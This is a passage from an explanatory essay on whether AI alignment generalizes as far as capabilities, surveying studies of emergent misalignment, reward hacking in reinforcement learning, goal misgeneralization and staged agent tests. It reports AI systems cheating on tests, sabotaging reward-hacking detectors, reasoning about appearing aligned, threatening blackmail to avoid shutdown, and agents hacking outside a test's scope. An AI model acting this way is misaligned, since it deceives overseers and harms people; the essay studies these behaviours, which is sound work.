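Miles Wang and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found an activity pattern inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. In their explanation, the model had learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, and the easiest way to fit the insecure code was to write more like a bad one. They also found that training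 on a few hundred harmless examples could undo the change.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether something similar could happen in ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and their colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that they knew allowed cheating. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran. Such cheating is called *reward hacking* because the model earns the reward without doing the work.

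Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests that were not part of its training. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half its answers to a simple question about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while pursuing something else. The researchers then gave it standard safety training, which mostly used chat-like conversations. After that, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved on many tasks where it acted by itself, so in this case the correction spread less widely than the misbehavior.

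One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75–90%. Mentioning a security class had a similar effect in the insecure code experiment. What spreads seems to depend on what an action means in the text the model learned from, where people who cheat when it is forbidden are often untrustworthy in other ways too.

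Good dispositions can spread by the same route. In the J-space study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, although the researchers had not trained its behavior there. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active during these tasks, and removing the patterns largely reversed the improvement.

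Training does not always produce such broad dispositions, though. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Pachocki points out that the agents kept to the limit against manipulating people into helping them, but did other things outside the scope of the test. He thinks rewarding good conduct during training works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covers.

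### Measuring both in the same situations

The experiments so far measured abilities and dispositions in different models, with different tests and after different kinds of training, so they do not show that one spreads further than the other. A fair comparison would measure both what a single trained system can do and what it pursues, before and after its situation changes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and his colleagues met this standard for simple game-playing agents. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level, then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, the agent kept its ability after the change but not its pursuit of the coin. However, "get the coin" and "go right"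 had always earned the same reward during training, so nothing taught the agent which was intended. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often.

No 2026 study does this properly for language models, but two come close. The first, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), held the training method and number of examples constant and changed only the kind of example and the source of the reward. When the reward came from a model of what people prefer and the examples were open-ended conversations, conversation improved, and reasoning and coding also improved a lot. When the reward came from checking answers, reasoning improved but conversation gained much less. Training on what people prefer therefore spread further than training on correct answers, which gives some support to Millidge's view that alignment generalizes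 further than capabilities. The support is limited because good conversation is largely an ability, and people can prefer a flattering answer to an honest one.

In a staged scenario from the J-space study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and finds out that an executive is having an affair and is also planning to shut the model down. It never tried blackmail, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The model could have written the threat in either condition, so its behavior changed although its ability probably did not. But the researchers did not measure its abilities separately, and switching off the patterns may have disrupted its reasoning in other ways.

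Incidents outside such experiments are harder to interpret, because harm requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed. Suppose an older model tries something forbidden in 5% of tasks and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and so causes harm in 1% of tasks. A newer model tries in only 3% of tasks but succeeds in 80% of its attempts, so it causes harm in 2.4% of tasks, more than twice as many, even though its dispositions have improved. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a company's judgment of its own product, but a rise in incidents would not by itself refute it.

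*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is evidence that a leading developer still cannot count on a model to respect limits, even after years of work on the problem. It is also evidence that developers can catch such a failure before release, which natural selection could not do.

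The report on GPT-6.1 Astra is much weaker evidence that abilities spread further than dispositions. It does not establish whether the model exceeded its scope only in new kinds of tasks or in familiar ones too. If it did so in both, training never instilled the disposition to stay within scope, so there was nothing to generalize. Training might also have instilled the wrong disposition, by rewarding the model for finishing tasks when exceeding its scope helped it finish them. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish how often the model exceeded its scope and how well it did the assigned work, both on tasks like those in training and on tasks unlike them.
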